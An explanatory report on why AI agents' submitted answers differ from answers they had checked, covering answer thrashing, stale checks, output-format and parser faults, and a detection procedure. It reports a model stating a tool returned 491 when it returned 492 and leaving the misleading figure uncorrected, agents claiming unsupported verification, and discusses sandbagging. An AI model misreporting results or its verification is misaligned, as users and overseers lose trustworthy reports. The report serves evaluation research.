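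Anthropic thinks a wrong label in the training data caused this. This kind of training rewards the model when its answer matches a stored one. The stored answer for this problem was wrong, so training rewarded the model for writing 48, and it seems to have memorised that. Anthropic's researchers tested the idea with an attribution graph, which traces how features inside the network contribute to an output. The graph led from the written 48 back to a feature that promotes writing "48". This feature was already active while the model was processing the question, so the memorised answer was available before the model had calculated anything.

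That is good evidence for one transcript, and Anthropic often saw thrashing on other problems with wrong labels. But wrong labels could not explain every case in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which also thrashed on ordinary strings such as variable names in code. *Answer Thrashing*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, describes a case in which the model tried to write "UseDefaultIfEmpty" and kept producing "UseFieldNameByDefault". In another, it kept writing 81.0 mW although its reasoning gave 405 or 810 mW. Anthropic now suspects that memorised sequences can cause thrashing even if they were never the answer to a problem.

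Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in something like 0.01% of training transcripts, and about 70% less often in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. At a rate of 0.01%, a model would thrash about once in 30 passes through all 338 FrontierMath problems. The rate on a benchmark could be lower, because Anthropic does not expect thrashing at any appreciable level outside training, but it could be higher on a problem that the model saw in training with a wrong label.

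In these episodes, Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the correct answer in the text meant for the user. Occasionally it gave up and returned something empty, such as an empty list. If it had already tested a correct list, the empty submission would be a mismatch. The triangle example falls just outside the definition because the model derived 24 in writing and did not test it with a tool.

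Later system cards track a more common behaviour, in which a model commits to an answer and then changes it at least ten times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports this in no more than 4% of transcripts at any stage of that model's post-training, compared with more than 10% early in post-training for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that this model had the lowest rate of those compared.

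These percentages are hundreds of times higher than the estimate for thrashing, but they count something different. In the Opus 5 example, the model had found two defensible answers to a probability problem, 1/3 and 2/5, and switched between them 30 times before settling on one. It was undecided, whereas the model in the triangle example had worked out the answer and failed to write it. Indecision can still produce a mismatch, because a simulation would confirm either answer depending on which reading the model had programmed. The model could easily confirm 2/5 in code and then submit 1/3.

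### Revisions that replace one wrong answer with another

A model may also submit a different answer because it has rechecked its result and found what it takes to be a mistake. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) measured what happens after a model changes an answer during self-correction or debate. In self-correction, a model answers a question and is then told to review and revise its answer. In debate, three copies of a model answer separately, then read each other's answers and respond over several rounds. The study tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions from four mathematics and science benchmarks.

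Across 14 combinations of model, benchmark and procedure, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong. The lowest rate was for Gemini debating graduate-level science questions, and the highest was for a very small Llama model on school arithmetic. Models also differed greatly in how often they changed an answer. On the same hard mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 changed its answer in 9.15% of debate responses and Gemini in 1.26%.

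Most of the answers that models revised late may already have been wrong, which would weaken the argument against late revision. Nilayam and colleagues report that less than 2% of all changes were to answers that had been correct. Replacing one wrong answer with another wastes effort but doesn't lower the score.

That 2% is hard to reconcile with some of their other results, though. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to the science questions, it changed 21.65% of them, and about 34% of the changes led to a correct answer. That alone should have raised its accuracy by about 7 points, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%. So about 9% of all its answers must have gone from correct to wrong or unreadable, which is equal to over 40% of the number it changed. The scoring program's failures to read an answer might account for some of the loss, but probably not most of it, so reviewing seems to have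 replaced many correct answers in this group with wrong ones.

The study only partly matches the case considered here, because its models had no tools and so no answer had passed a local check before the model changed it. The instruction to review may also prompt changes that a model would not make on its own, and the researchers turned off Gemini's separate reasoning step. Revising an answer that passed a check should do more harm on average, because the original answer is more likely to be right. But a model presumably revises the answers there is reason to doubt, and those are less likely than average to be right, even among answers that passed. Finding out which effect is larger would require grading both the checked answer and its replacement in the same runs.

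### Can a transcript show intent?

Nilayam and colleagues treat any change of answer as a sign that the model has stopped relying on the earlier one, but they note that this is only a proxy. An answer can also change because of formatting, randomness or a fresh calculation that gives a different result. Likewise, a mismatch between the checked and submitted values doesn't show why they differ, and finding the reason requires reading the text between them.

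If the mismatch were an accident, the model usually wouldn't discuss changing its answer. It might write that it is submitting the verified list and then submit a different one. The submitted answer would often differ from the verified one by only a single number or a missing row, or it might match a candidate that the model had rejected earlier. Thrashing is an unusual accident because the model comments on it at length where its reasoning is visible.

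If the model disagreed with the tool's result, the transcript should contain more evidence of that. Its reasoning would normally include both values, along with an argument for the one it submitted or at least a separate calculation that leads to it. The model may also make more tool calls after the surprising result. Yang and colleagues found that agents often made more calls when the tool's output was false, especially with the code executor.

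A model might deliberately underperform, which is often called sandbagging. It would then submit a wrong answer despite being capable of the right one, and in a transcript this could look just like an accident. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 found no instances of sandbagging.

These signs are not very reliable, because models do not always explain what they are doing. In more than half of the judged runs in the HotpotQA experiment, the model departed from false evidence and reached the right answer without mentioning that the evidence was wrong. A missing explanation is therefore weak evidence of an accident. Stated doubts are also an imperfect guide. Yang and colleagues found that an agent questioned the tool's output in its reasoning and even mentioned the correct value, then gave the user the false one.

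Rerunning the model from the point just after the check can help identify the cause. If it submits 17 in 19 of 20 reruns, the original 18 was probably a slip. If it submits 18 most of the time, the cause is more systematic, such as a firm but mistaken argument or a memorised answer, though rerunning alone can't show which.

The best evidence about a model's intent comes from examining its internal activity, though even that can be hard to interpret. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it a tool that returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. This looks like a lie from the transcript alone, and Anthropic's researchers first suspected one too, because features associated with deception were active in the network.

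An attribution graph suggested a more innocent origin. The model had already computed 491 while processing the question, before it called the tool. When it reported the result, the tool's output pushed it towards a number ending in 92, but its earlier calculation pushed it more strongly towards one ending in 91. The deception features became active only after the model had written 491. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal state in words. The oracle's description of the state just after "491" mentioned a deceptive response.

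Anthropic concludes that the model did not set out to deceive, but then registered that its report was misleading and still did not correct it. Leaving the number in place was therefore not entirely accidental, even though it got there by accident. Few people who read transcripts can examine a model's internals this way, so for most mismatches they can confidently describe what changed but only guess why.

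## How can work change between the last check and the submission?

In many coding tasks, the model edits files in a software project, and the harness collects a patch, a record of every line that differs from the original project. The grader applies the patch to a fresh copy and runs its own tests. Because the harness takes the patch directly from the files, the model can't miscopy its work, but it can still change the files after its tests pass. That makes its last passed check a stale check, one run on an earlier version of the work.

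The last passed check still covers the submission if every file that can affect the test's result is the same at submission as when the check ran. Deleting a scratch script or fixing a typo in the documentation usually leaves the check valid, but changing one line of the program may invalidate it. The submitted patch must also contain everything the check relied on. If it leaves out a file that the test used, the grader's copy of the project will lack the model's version of that file, even if nothing in the model's own folder has changed.

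Late changes are often improvements, as in the terminal tasks described earlier. The risk comes from a change that no check follows.

### The missing parser table

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) traces a stale check through four runs of one task. The task is to fix a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. The string 10+3J/m/s/kpc2 should mean joules divided by metres, by seconds and by square kiloparsecs, but Astropy put some of those units on the wrong side of the division.

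The file cds.py contains the grammar, the rules for reading a unit. Astropy reads units using a parser table, which is generated from the grammar and stored in cds_parsetab.py. The project's version history includes both files, so changing the grammar means regenerating the table and submitting both.

In all four runs, the model, MiniMax-M2.7, found the grammar, reproduced the wrong output, corrected the rule for repeated division, regenerated the table and confirmed that the reported examples passed. In two runs, it submitted both cds.py and the regenerated table, and the patch passed the official tests. In the other two, it either restored the old table with a checkout command or left the new one out, so the submitted patch changed only cds.py.

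| State of the project | Grammar | Parser table | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | old | old | Wrong units |
| When the local check passed | new | new | Reported examples pass |
| Submitted in the two failed runs | new | old | Official tests fail |

The checkout command restores the stored version of a file and is a normal way to keep generated files out of a patch, where they make the real change harder to review. The model had also cleaned up earlier in these runs, and in some cases it then regenerated the table and passed its check again. Zou and colleagues therefore don't consider the command wrong in itself. It did harm because the table was part of the last state that had passed, and the model submitted without testing the files as they stood after the command.

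Whether another check would have caught the problem depends on how the table went missing. If the model had restored the old table in its working folder, rerunning the examples would very likely have produced the wrong units again. If it had only left the new table out of the patch, the rerun would have passed, because the new table was still in the folder. The model would have had to apply its patch to a clean copy of the project and run the examples there to see that failure.

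These two failures are mismatches in the sense defined earlier, and they probably caused the model to fail the task, since the two runs that submitted both files succeeded. But Zou and colleagues chose this single task as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

### Judging an action before it runs

Zou and colleagues propose using a small model, which they call a verifier, to judge the agent's next action before the harness executes it. They trained it from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using data from 500 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. At steps in those runs, the researchers sampled alternative actions from weaker and stronger models, executed them to see what happened, and had GPT-5.6 score them.

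During a new run, the verifier has to predict the outcome of a proposed action, because the action has not happened yet. If the verifier's score for the action meets a threshold, the harness executes it. Otherwise, the agent proposes more actions and the harness executes the one with the highest score.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from real Python projects, the verifier raised MiniMax-M2.7's success rate from 75.47% to 77.20% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 72.60% to 74.27%. Costs rose by 9% and 13%, respectively. The agent compared alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps, which is between one and two steps in a typical run.

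These gains are probably real but small, at about nine tasks for MiniMax and eight for DeepSeek. They are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, and the researchers chose MiniMax's threshold using 202 of the same 500 tasks. However, the researchers did not retune the threshold for DeepSeek, and all four versions of the verifier they tested beat the baseline on both models.

An earlier experiment is more relevant to stale checks. MiniMax compared its own alternative actions, and the researchers varied when it did so. Comparing actions only while wrapping up gave the best result, 76.6%, against 75.5% with no comparison. Comparing them at every step gave 76.0% and more than doubled the cost, and comparing them at every fifth step gave 75.0%. You'd expect this pattern if the final steps were especially risky. But the researchers ran each strategy on the benchmark only once,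 and the best one beat the baseline by only about six tasks.

Zou and colleagues argue that a verifier should penalise late cleanup that removes files from a state that passed, unless the agent tests the result. The benchmark scores don't show how often their verifier did this. The verifier would have to recognise from the history that the parser table was part of the passing state. A harness that reran the check on the final patch wouldn't have to work that out.

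### The risk of tidying a working patch

Agents leave little debugging code in the patches they submit. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, reverted one block at a time and reran the task's tests, counting a block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, they found 3,987 unneeded blocks, of which only 154 came from steps where the agent was exploring or debugging.

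The study shows how easily tidying can break a working patch. In one experiment, software removed code from 2,495 working patches when the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests did not seem to depend on it. Afterwards, only 89% of the patches still solved the task. The study can't show how often agents break their own patches by tidying them, because every run in it succeeded.

Asking the agent to review its own patch was more precise, but roughly a third of the code it marked as unneeded was necessary. An agent that acts on such a review after its last test could easily remove part of the fix.

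### How often agents check again after a change

Zhu, Tong and Ren (2026) explain in *Post-Edit Re-Verification in Simulator-Backed Engineering Agents* that if an agent tests a design in state A and then changes it to state B, the test is still evidence about A, but not automatically about B.

In one experiment, five Qwen models worked on a simulated gas-processing system whose outlet pressure was too low. The models could adjust a valve and request a new simulation. In one version of the prompt, they had to request a simulation after each substantial change. The other version left out that instruction but still indicated whether the design had changed since the last simulation.

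The models ran a new simulation after their first change and before making another in only 32 of 120 runs without the instruction, compared with 94 with it. The largest model went from 0 of 24 to 21 of 24, while another almost never followed the instruction. So for most of these models, information that the design had changed was not enough to prompt a recheck.

The comparison with stale checks is loose, because the earlier simulation had failed and the models were still repairing their work. A model has more reason to test again after a failure than after a success, so models might retest even less often after late tidying. But the researchers had turned off the models' reasoning, which may have made them less careful than usual.

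*Relic* (2026) describes a coding protocol that stops an agent from proceeding when the code has changed and the agent has not checked the current version. The protocol did this 26 times in 25 runs. Without it, an agent might still have tested its work before submitting, so these cases would not necessarily have ended in unchecked submissions.

In *CUA-SWE* (2026), agents could edit a program's code and operate the running program through its graphical interface. In 64 of the 116 runs with edits, the agent used the interface to check the relevant behaviour after its last substantial edit. In 38 it did not, and the records were inconclusive for the other 14. On web tasks, agents that made this final check succeeded 45.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for those that didn't. The rates were 83.7% and 10.6% on mobile tasks and 68.1% and 5.9% on tasks in deploying and running software, but only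 16.6% and 12.8% on games.

The check itself may not account for all of that difference. An agent that is stuck, or runs out of time halfway through a repair, will probably neither check its final edit nor solve the task. The groups are also small, with 10 and 11 runs on mobile tasks. An agent that skipped the interface may have run ordinary code tests instead.

Some developers consider the timing of tests when they choose runs to train on. The scoring guide in *MetaCurate* (2026) gives +2 to a run that passes the relevant tests after its final edit and −1 to a run that tested early but not after its final edit. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that in every failed attempt at one Rust programming task, the model edited the code and then kept reading without running any tests. When a new attempt reached the same point, their software tried both more reading and a test run,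 and continued with the test run.

Evidence also suggests that most failures begin much earlier. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimated where 47 failed coding runs lost their chance of success. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through, and in no run was it the last step. A change that makes a check stale can come before the last step, as in the Astropy runs, which went wrong when the model dropped the table shortly before submitting. Still, a median of 28% suggests that late cleanup explains a minority of failures.

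### Claims of verification

Some harnesses ask the agent to state whether it verified its work, and a stale check can make that statement false. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied such claims as part of a larger experiment on agents that get stuck. They added faults to solvable repair tasks, such as making the source code read-only. Across eight models, when only outside help could fix the fault, agents saw enough evidence of it in 98.6% of runs, but 33.5% still carried on until they reached the harness's limit. Giving them a tool for requesting human help reduced this to 6.6%.

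When an agent finishes, it sets a field called "verified" to true or false. A "true" counts as supported only if the agent ran a relevant check on the version it delivered, after its last change to the source code. Passing the official tests isn't enough, because a patch can be correct even if the agent never checked it.

Chen and colleagues applied this standard in a follow-up with one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. They compared an ordinary harness with one that reminded the agent of the evidence when it seemed to be stuck. Each harness ran 510 times, covering 102 tasks with each of five faults. If the agent asked for help, software removed the fault and let the agent continue. The table shows how many runs contained an unsupported claim.

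| Part of the experiment | Ordinary harness | With reminders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial phase, before any help | 13 of 510 | 5 of 510 | 0.035 |
| Whole run, including work after help | 22 of 510 | 32 of 510 | 0.156 |
| Separate runs with no added fault | 14 of 149 | 13 of 149 | not given |

Over the whole run, agents with reminders seem no more honest or careful than those without, and may be less so, although they look better in the initial phase alone. This is probably because they asked for help more often, so 217 of them continued in a repaired environment, compared with 83 under the ordinary harness. Those continued runs produced 27 and 9 unsupported claims, or about 12% and 11%. The reminders apparently gave agents more opportunities to make a claim without changing how often the claim was unsupported.

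The labels are weak evidence, however. The only labeller was Codex, an AI coding assistant, which could see the experiment's overall results as it worked. No independent person checked its judgements. Chen and colleagues also did not adjust these p-values for the number of comparisons they made, so 0.035 is not convincing. With only 13 and 5 cases, changing a few labels would change the result.

The runs with no added fault are the closest to ordinary coding work, and about 9% of them contained an unsupported claim. Stale checks can account for only part of that 9%, because the "unsupported claim" label also covers agents that ran no relevant check.

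It is hard to tell which claims are supported without a record of the files at each check. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, the eight models made 5,674 claims of verification. The researchers found that 37 were supported and 17 were contradicted, but they could not settle the other 5,620, so the true share of contradicted claims could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.35%.

In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) avoided this difficulty by saving the exact state of the project whenever the agent ran a check. They were looking for weak checks, and found that 46.0% of the passed checks they could compare gave no information about the bug. Rerunning such a check on the final files would make its result current, but it would still give no information about the bug.

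### Time of check and time of use

Computer security has a much older version of this problem, called time of check to time of use. A program checks that a file is safe, then opens it a moment later. If an attacker swaps the file in between, the program opens a file it never checked. Matt Bishop and Michael Dilger analysed such gaps in file access in 1996. A standard defence is to make the check and the use a single operation that nothing can interrupt.

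Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, applied the idea to agents built on language models. An agent might read a calendar in one tool call and book a meeting in the next, after someone else has changed the calendar. They examined 66 tasks involving banking, travel, messaging and office work, and judged that 56 could go wrong in this way. Their defences included rewriting the user's request, monitoring for risky pairs of tool calls, and combining such pairs into one call. Together, these reduced the share of runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. Combining calls cut the average gap between the check and the use from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

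In their study, an attacker or another process makes the change. In a stale check, the agent makes the change itself, as MiniMax did when it dropped the parser table. Locking other users out of the project or working faster would not have helped. But the agent's own changes are easier to trace, because the harness records its commands in order, including any that altered a file after the last passed test. An outsider's edit may not appear in the transcript at all.

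## When is the answer format or the testing software at fault?

The testing software can also cause a mismatch, because it limits what the model can submit and determines how the submission is read. Suppose a developer mistypes the number puzzle's limit of 12 as 10, so the software accepts only whole numbers up to 10. A model that has checked [0,1,4,9,11] can't submit it, and no list within the mistyped limit is correct. In the transcript, this would look like a model that passed its check and then submitted something else.

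### How software enforces a format

Some harnesses specify a format and reject answers that don't fit. Others enforce the format while the model is writing, which is called constrained decoding. The software turns the developer's JSON schema into a set of states and computes which tokens could come next in a valid answer from each state. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it does this once per schema, so looking up the allowed tokens at each step takes almost no time.

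The software then masks every other token, which means setting its probability to zero, and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the new probability of an allowed token $v$ as

$$P_C(v) = \frac{P(v)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{u\ \text{allowed}} P(u),$$

where $P$ is the model's own probability.

Suppose the model has written "[0,1,4,9," and the schema requires five whole numbers from 0 to 12. The model gives 90% to "11", 6% to "12" and 4% to tokens that would break the format, such as the start of a word. (This assumes that "11" and "12" are single tokens.) The allowed tokens have a total probability $Z$ of 0.96, so after masking "11" has 93.75% and "12" has 6.25%. Both become more likely because both fit the schema, even though one of them gives the wrong list.

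Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't make a correct answer less likely, provided that the answer fits the schema and the prompt and earlier reasoning stay the same. The probability of a whole answer under masking is its ordinary probability divided by the product of the $Z$ values at each step, none of which exceeds 1. The proof doesn't depend on the answer being correct, so it applies to any answer that fits the schema. Masking alone therefore doesn't make a model less likely to submit the candidate it checked, if that candidate fits the schema. However, a run that would have ended in a visible format error may now end in a correctly formatted but wrong list.

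Their experiments agree with the proof, at least for small models. Six Qwen models with up to 9 billion parameters had to join the last letters of several names. The researchers extracted the final answers from the same reasoning texts with and without constraints, and the constraints raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. The researchers say differences in the prompts and output formats caused most of the losses that others have blamed on constrained decoding.

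Some of those losses are large. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that enforcing JSON raised one model's accuracy from 0% to 75% but cut Hermes-4-405B's from 92.5% to 35.0%. If the proof's conditions held, masking could not have caused that drop. The prompt may have differed, the schema may have excluded some right answers, or the constraint may have left the model no room to write out its work. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) raises this last concern about models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, which may need to write out partial calculations but can put them only in the answer's fields.

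Even field names can affect the answer. The model writes each name before its value, so the name is part of the text it uses to generate the value, as *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out.

### Valid form, wrong value

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured how often models get the format right and the contents wrong. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a JSON schema, and compared every value in the reply with the correct one. The texts were encyclopedia passages, scanned documents converted to text, and meeting transcripts. The table shows the model with the most accurate values for each type of text.

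| Source | Model | Replies that fit the schema | Values exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia passages | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| Scanned documents | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Meeting transcripts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |

For the encyclopedia passages, 99.9% of GPT-5.4's replies matched the schema, but only 82.5% of its values were correct and 48.6% of its replies were entirely correct. Format errors explain almost none of that gap. In one meeting transcript, the target market was people aged "15 to 35 years", and a model returned "25 to 35". Both are valid strings, so no schema would catch the error.

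Strict scoring explains part of the gap. It marks "United States" wrong when the answer key has "American", and marks a correct list wrong when the items are in a different order. When Singh and colleagues gave partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4's score on the encyclopedia passages rose to 88.7%.

They also tested whether enforcing the schema helped, using three models on the 115 meeting transcripts. The share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. The share of valid replies rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. True masking should make every completed reply valid, so some replies may have hit the length limit, or the provider may have applied the schema in some other way. A setting called "structured output" is therefore not proof that the software enforced the format.

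None of these wrong values is a mismatch in the sense used here, because the models had no tools and checked nothing. The researchers also turned reasoning off or down as far as they could. The benchmark shows that a valid format is weak evidence of correct contents, but it doesn't measure how often a model changes a value it has checked.

### When the answer format blocks the tools

An enforced format can stop a model from checking anything. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) describe this happening while they tested agents that look up values in electronic component datasheets. The agents had tools for opening a datasheet, searching it and extracting its tables, and had to return each value in a fixed JSON format.

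To get that format, the researchers' software set an option called output_format in every request. With Anthropic's models, the option affected only the final message. The server that ran Qwen, an open-weight model, applied a mask from the first token of every message, and this mask excluded the token that begins a tool call. Qwen made no tool calls but still filled in the form, including a made-up quotation from a datasheet it had never opened.

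The values were right, so the fault did not show in the scores, and someone found it only by reading a log. These runs contain no mismatch, since Qwen never checked a candidate. But anyone who saw only the transcript might think Qwen had decided not to use its tools.

Ye and Lin removed the option and gave the model a submission tool that took the fields of the answer as arguments. Submitting was now just another tool call, so the model could read the datasheet before submitting. Qwen then used its tools about as much as the other models did.

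The new arrangement counted an answer only if the model made that last call, which created a new way to fail. In three rounds of 25 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 passed all 25 each time, while Qwen3.6-27B passed 23, 19 and 15. Of Qwen's 18 failures, 17 were runs that timed out or ended without a submission. Ye and Lin blame a known conflict between Qwen's reasoning mode and the serving software. With reasoning off, Qwen passed 25, 24 and 24. A later change to the server broke tool calls with large schemas. Qwen repeated a single token until it reached the output limit, but the server reported every request as successful.

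*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) reproduced the blocked tool calls in a controlled test. The researchers gave seven models business questions that required a search. When only the tools were on, every model used them in every run. When a JSON schema was also on, the six open-weight models never called a tool, while GPT-5.4-mini still did every time. Each condition had only five rounds, but a fall from 100% to 0% in six models is unlikely to be due to chance.

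They also traced the cause through the serving software. A Qwen tool call starts with an angle bracket, but a JSON object must start with a brace. The mask therefore blocks the tool call at the first token, and everything after the brace is part of the answer. A JSON string may contain an angle bracket, so Li and colleagues are wrong to say that one can never appear in valid JSON, but a bracket inside a string would not start a tool call.

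Instructing the models to use a tool made no difference, and neither did a setting meant to force a tool call. Training on 6,000 examples didn't help either, because the mask acts after the model computes its probabilities. Some replies contained empty lists, "Simulated Web Search Results" was listed as the source in one, and others had a field indicating that a search was needed.

Splitting the work into two requests solved the problem. The model first used its tools with no schema, then received the results and wrote the answer with the schema on and the tools off. Every run now called tools and returned valid JSON. But the model has to retype the results in the second request, so it can still make copying errors.

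### Two tools with contradictory rules

A submission tool can also have faulty rules. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues, 2026) examines 8,199 runs of an agent in LibreDB Studio, an open-source program for working with databases. In data-analysis tasks, the model had to both show a result with the present_answer tool and file its claims, with evidence, using the compose_report tool.

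One model with 3 billion parameters passed every run on the other five kinds of task but failed all five data-analysis runs. Its calls to present_answer identified the right kind of result, but the server refused them because they left out the "presentation" field, which specifies how to display the result. Its calls to compose_report included that field, and the server refused those too and returned an instruction to remove it. The model had produced both parts of the answer but attached one to the wrong tool, so the run scored zero.

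The server's rules were contradictory. It required a field on one tool, returned an instruction to remove that field from the other, and then failed the run because the field was missing. The records don't include the order of the calls, so Bozoğlan and colleagues don't claim that the model deleted the field because of the instruction.

Other answers were lost to formatting errors. The researchers read 69 messages in which a model had stopped working, and 27 contained a complete tool call written as ordinary text, which the server did not execute. All 27 had errors in their JSON, usually the same misplaced bracket. In some calls that the server refused, the values were right but the field names were not the ones the server required. For example, a model put a database command in a field called "change" and its explanation in one called "reason".

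These problems stayed hidden for ten days because the server logged the reason for each refusal but not what the model had tried to submit. Once the researchers could see the refused calls, they made five changes to the server and left the models and prompts unchanged. Six models improved, including Llama 3.1 8B, which went from 10 to 24 successful runs out of 30. The true effect is probably smaller, because the researchers chose models that had scored badly, and some of the earlier scores combined runs from different days and settings. The researchers also contribute to the software they were testing.

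In 36.2% of 2,100 failed runs, the model used its tools and stayed within the time limits but never successfully submitted an answer. The plausible range is 22% to 49% because failures varied so much between models. The runs came mostly from small models using one product with unusually strict submission rules, so the share could be much lower elsewhere.

### Too little room to answer

Many harnesses limit the length of a reply, and a model can reach the limit before it gives an answer. Huang and Liu (2026), in *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance*, tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 65 mathematics problems under six conditions, with a limit of 32 tokens per reply. The instructions allowed the model to continue its derivation, and it did so until it ran out of tokens. None of the 390 replies contained a valid final answer.

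The researchers then asked for a single line with the final answer and no explanation. With the same model and the same 32-token limit, all 390 replies had the right format, and the scoring software could read 389 of them. This comparison did not measure whether the answers were correct. Few agents are limited to 32 tokens, but an agent close to the token limit for its whole run could have little more than that left for its submission.

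A response without a final answer can still contain useful work. Huang and Liu took 198 problems on which the model had written 1,024 tokens without reaching a final answer, and asked it again for a one-line answer. It got 18 right when it saw only the question and 67 right when it also saw its unfinished draft. These drafts contained no tool checks, so the experiment doesn't show how often a length limit cuts off an answer that the model has already checked.

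A limit can also cut an answer off partway. If the reply stops at "[0, 1, 4, 9, 1", a strict parser (the program that reads the answer) reports an error. A more lenient parser might add the missing bracket and pass [0,1,4,9,1] to the grader, even though the model had not finished writing the list.

### Finding the step where the value changed

There is no good estimate of how often the answer format causes failures across many kinds of task. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of three leading models into 12 categories, including "wrong output schema". They covered 6,028 runs from 45 benchmarks, most of them labelled by an AI judge. But their chart doesn't show how often wrong schemas occurred, because it combines them with five other categories. The labellers' agreement on all six categories was under 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance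 and 1 is perfect.

*CTBench* (2026), which tests agents on faults in telecom networks, had experts first check whether the software could parse the final answer. If it couldn't, they recorded an "answer realization" failure. That label doesn't establish what was at fault, because it covers a model that ignored clear instructions but would also fit a server that cut the answer short.

A better way to find the cause is to save the checked candidate, the raw submission (what the model wrote, before any software repaired or shortened it) and the parsed submission that the grader received. An evaluator can then convert all three to a canonical form, so that differences in spacing or notation don't count, and compare them in that order. In each row below, the checked candidate is [0,1,4,9,11].

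| Raw submission | Parsed submission | Where the value changed | Likely source of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0,1,4,9,12] | [0,1,4,9,12] | Before or during writing | The model, unless a mask interfered |
| [0, 1, 4, 9, 1 | Error | During writing | The length limit |
| The list is [0,1,4,9,11], and I tested all 10 differences | 10 | During parsing | The parser or the instructions |
| [0,1,4,9,11] | [0,1,4,9,11] | Nowhere | If the score is zero, the local check or the grader |

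The model isn't necessarily at fault when its raw submission differs from the checked candidate, because masks and length limits can affect the answer while the model is writing it. One test is to put the checked candidate into the required format by hand and send it through the harness. If the schema rejects it or the parser changes it, the model could not have submitted it successfully in that form. The server's record of why the reply ended should show whether it reached the length limit.

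If the candidate passes through unchanged, the next step is to rerun the model from just after the check, several times each with and without the format enforced. Li and colleagues used this kind of comparison to show that the schema was blocking tool calls. A mismatch that appears only when the format is enforced suggests that the fault lies in the harness, or at least in how the model and harness interact.

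The raw submission should include any attempts that the server refused. In the database study, a log of only the accepted submissions would have made it look as though the model never submitted an answer.

When parsing changes the value, fault depends on the instructions. If they required a boxed answer and the model wrote a sentence instead, the model broke a clear rule. The harness is at fault if the instructions didn't include a format. Shi and colleagues found a programming task on which most agents passed 162 of 168 tests, and the other six required a data format that was missing from the task description.

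Parsers also reject correct answers written in notation they don't handle. Before Huang and Liu's main experiment, their software found no final answer in 201 replies. Three of those replies did state a conclusion, but in a notation the software didn't support.

If all three versions agree and the run still scores zero, the grader may be at fault. Shi and colleagues describe a grader that accepted "0.304" but rejected "30.4 percentage points", although the instructions did not specify units.

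## How is a mismatch found by comparing the record with the submission?

Finding a mismatch requires comparing the exact candidate that passed the local check with the answer the grader received. A harness can easily save the answer, but the candidate is harder to find because an ordinary transcript doesn't label it and the check may have printed only "True".

### The procedure

1. Record every tool call in order, with its complete input and output, and save a copy of any files it changed. Keep the submission both as the model wrote it and as the grader received it.
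2. Find the last passing check, meaning the last tool call that tested a complete answer and reported success.
3. Recover the exact candidate that this check tested, from its code, its output or the saved files.
4. Put the candidate and the submission in canonical form, so that equal values look the same.
5. Compare them under the task's rules.
6. Label the run. If the two are equivalent, it is a match. If they differ, repeat steps 3 to 5 for the earlier passing checks, leaving out any candidate that a later test rejected. The run is a match if one of these agrees with the submission and a mismatch if they all differ. It is undeterminable if none agrees and at least one is impossible to recover or compare.
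7. Rerun the check on the submission.

If no check passed, none of the three labels applies.

Finding the passing check takes some judgement. A search program that prints [0,1,4,9,11] has found a candidate, but this counts as a check only if the program also tests the candidate. Whoever applies the procedure should write down beforehand what counts as a check and apply the same rules to successful runs, since a submission that differs from the checked answer can still earn full marks.

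The rerun adds information that the comparison can't provide.

| Label from the comparison | Submission passes the rerun | Submission fails the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Expected result | The check gives varying results, or the canonical form hides a difference that matters |
| Mismatch | A different answer that also passes, such as the mirror-image list | The model submitted something that fails its own test |
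| Undeterminable | Still undeterminable | Mismatch |

Rerunning the check on the submission can reveal a mismatch even when the candidate is lost. If the check always gives the same result for the same answer, and the submission fails it, the submission can't be the answer that passed. The evaluator should use the submission's canonical form, since the check might otherwise fail only because its code requires a number and the submission is text.

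### A worked example

Suppose a model has to select nodes in a network and report what they cost. Its check passes on

`{"nodes":[3,1,2],"cost":41.50}`

and it submits

`{"cost":"41.5","nodes":[1,2,3]}`

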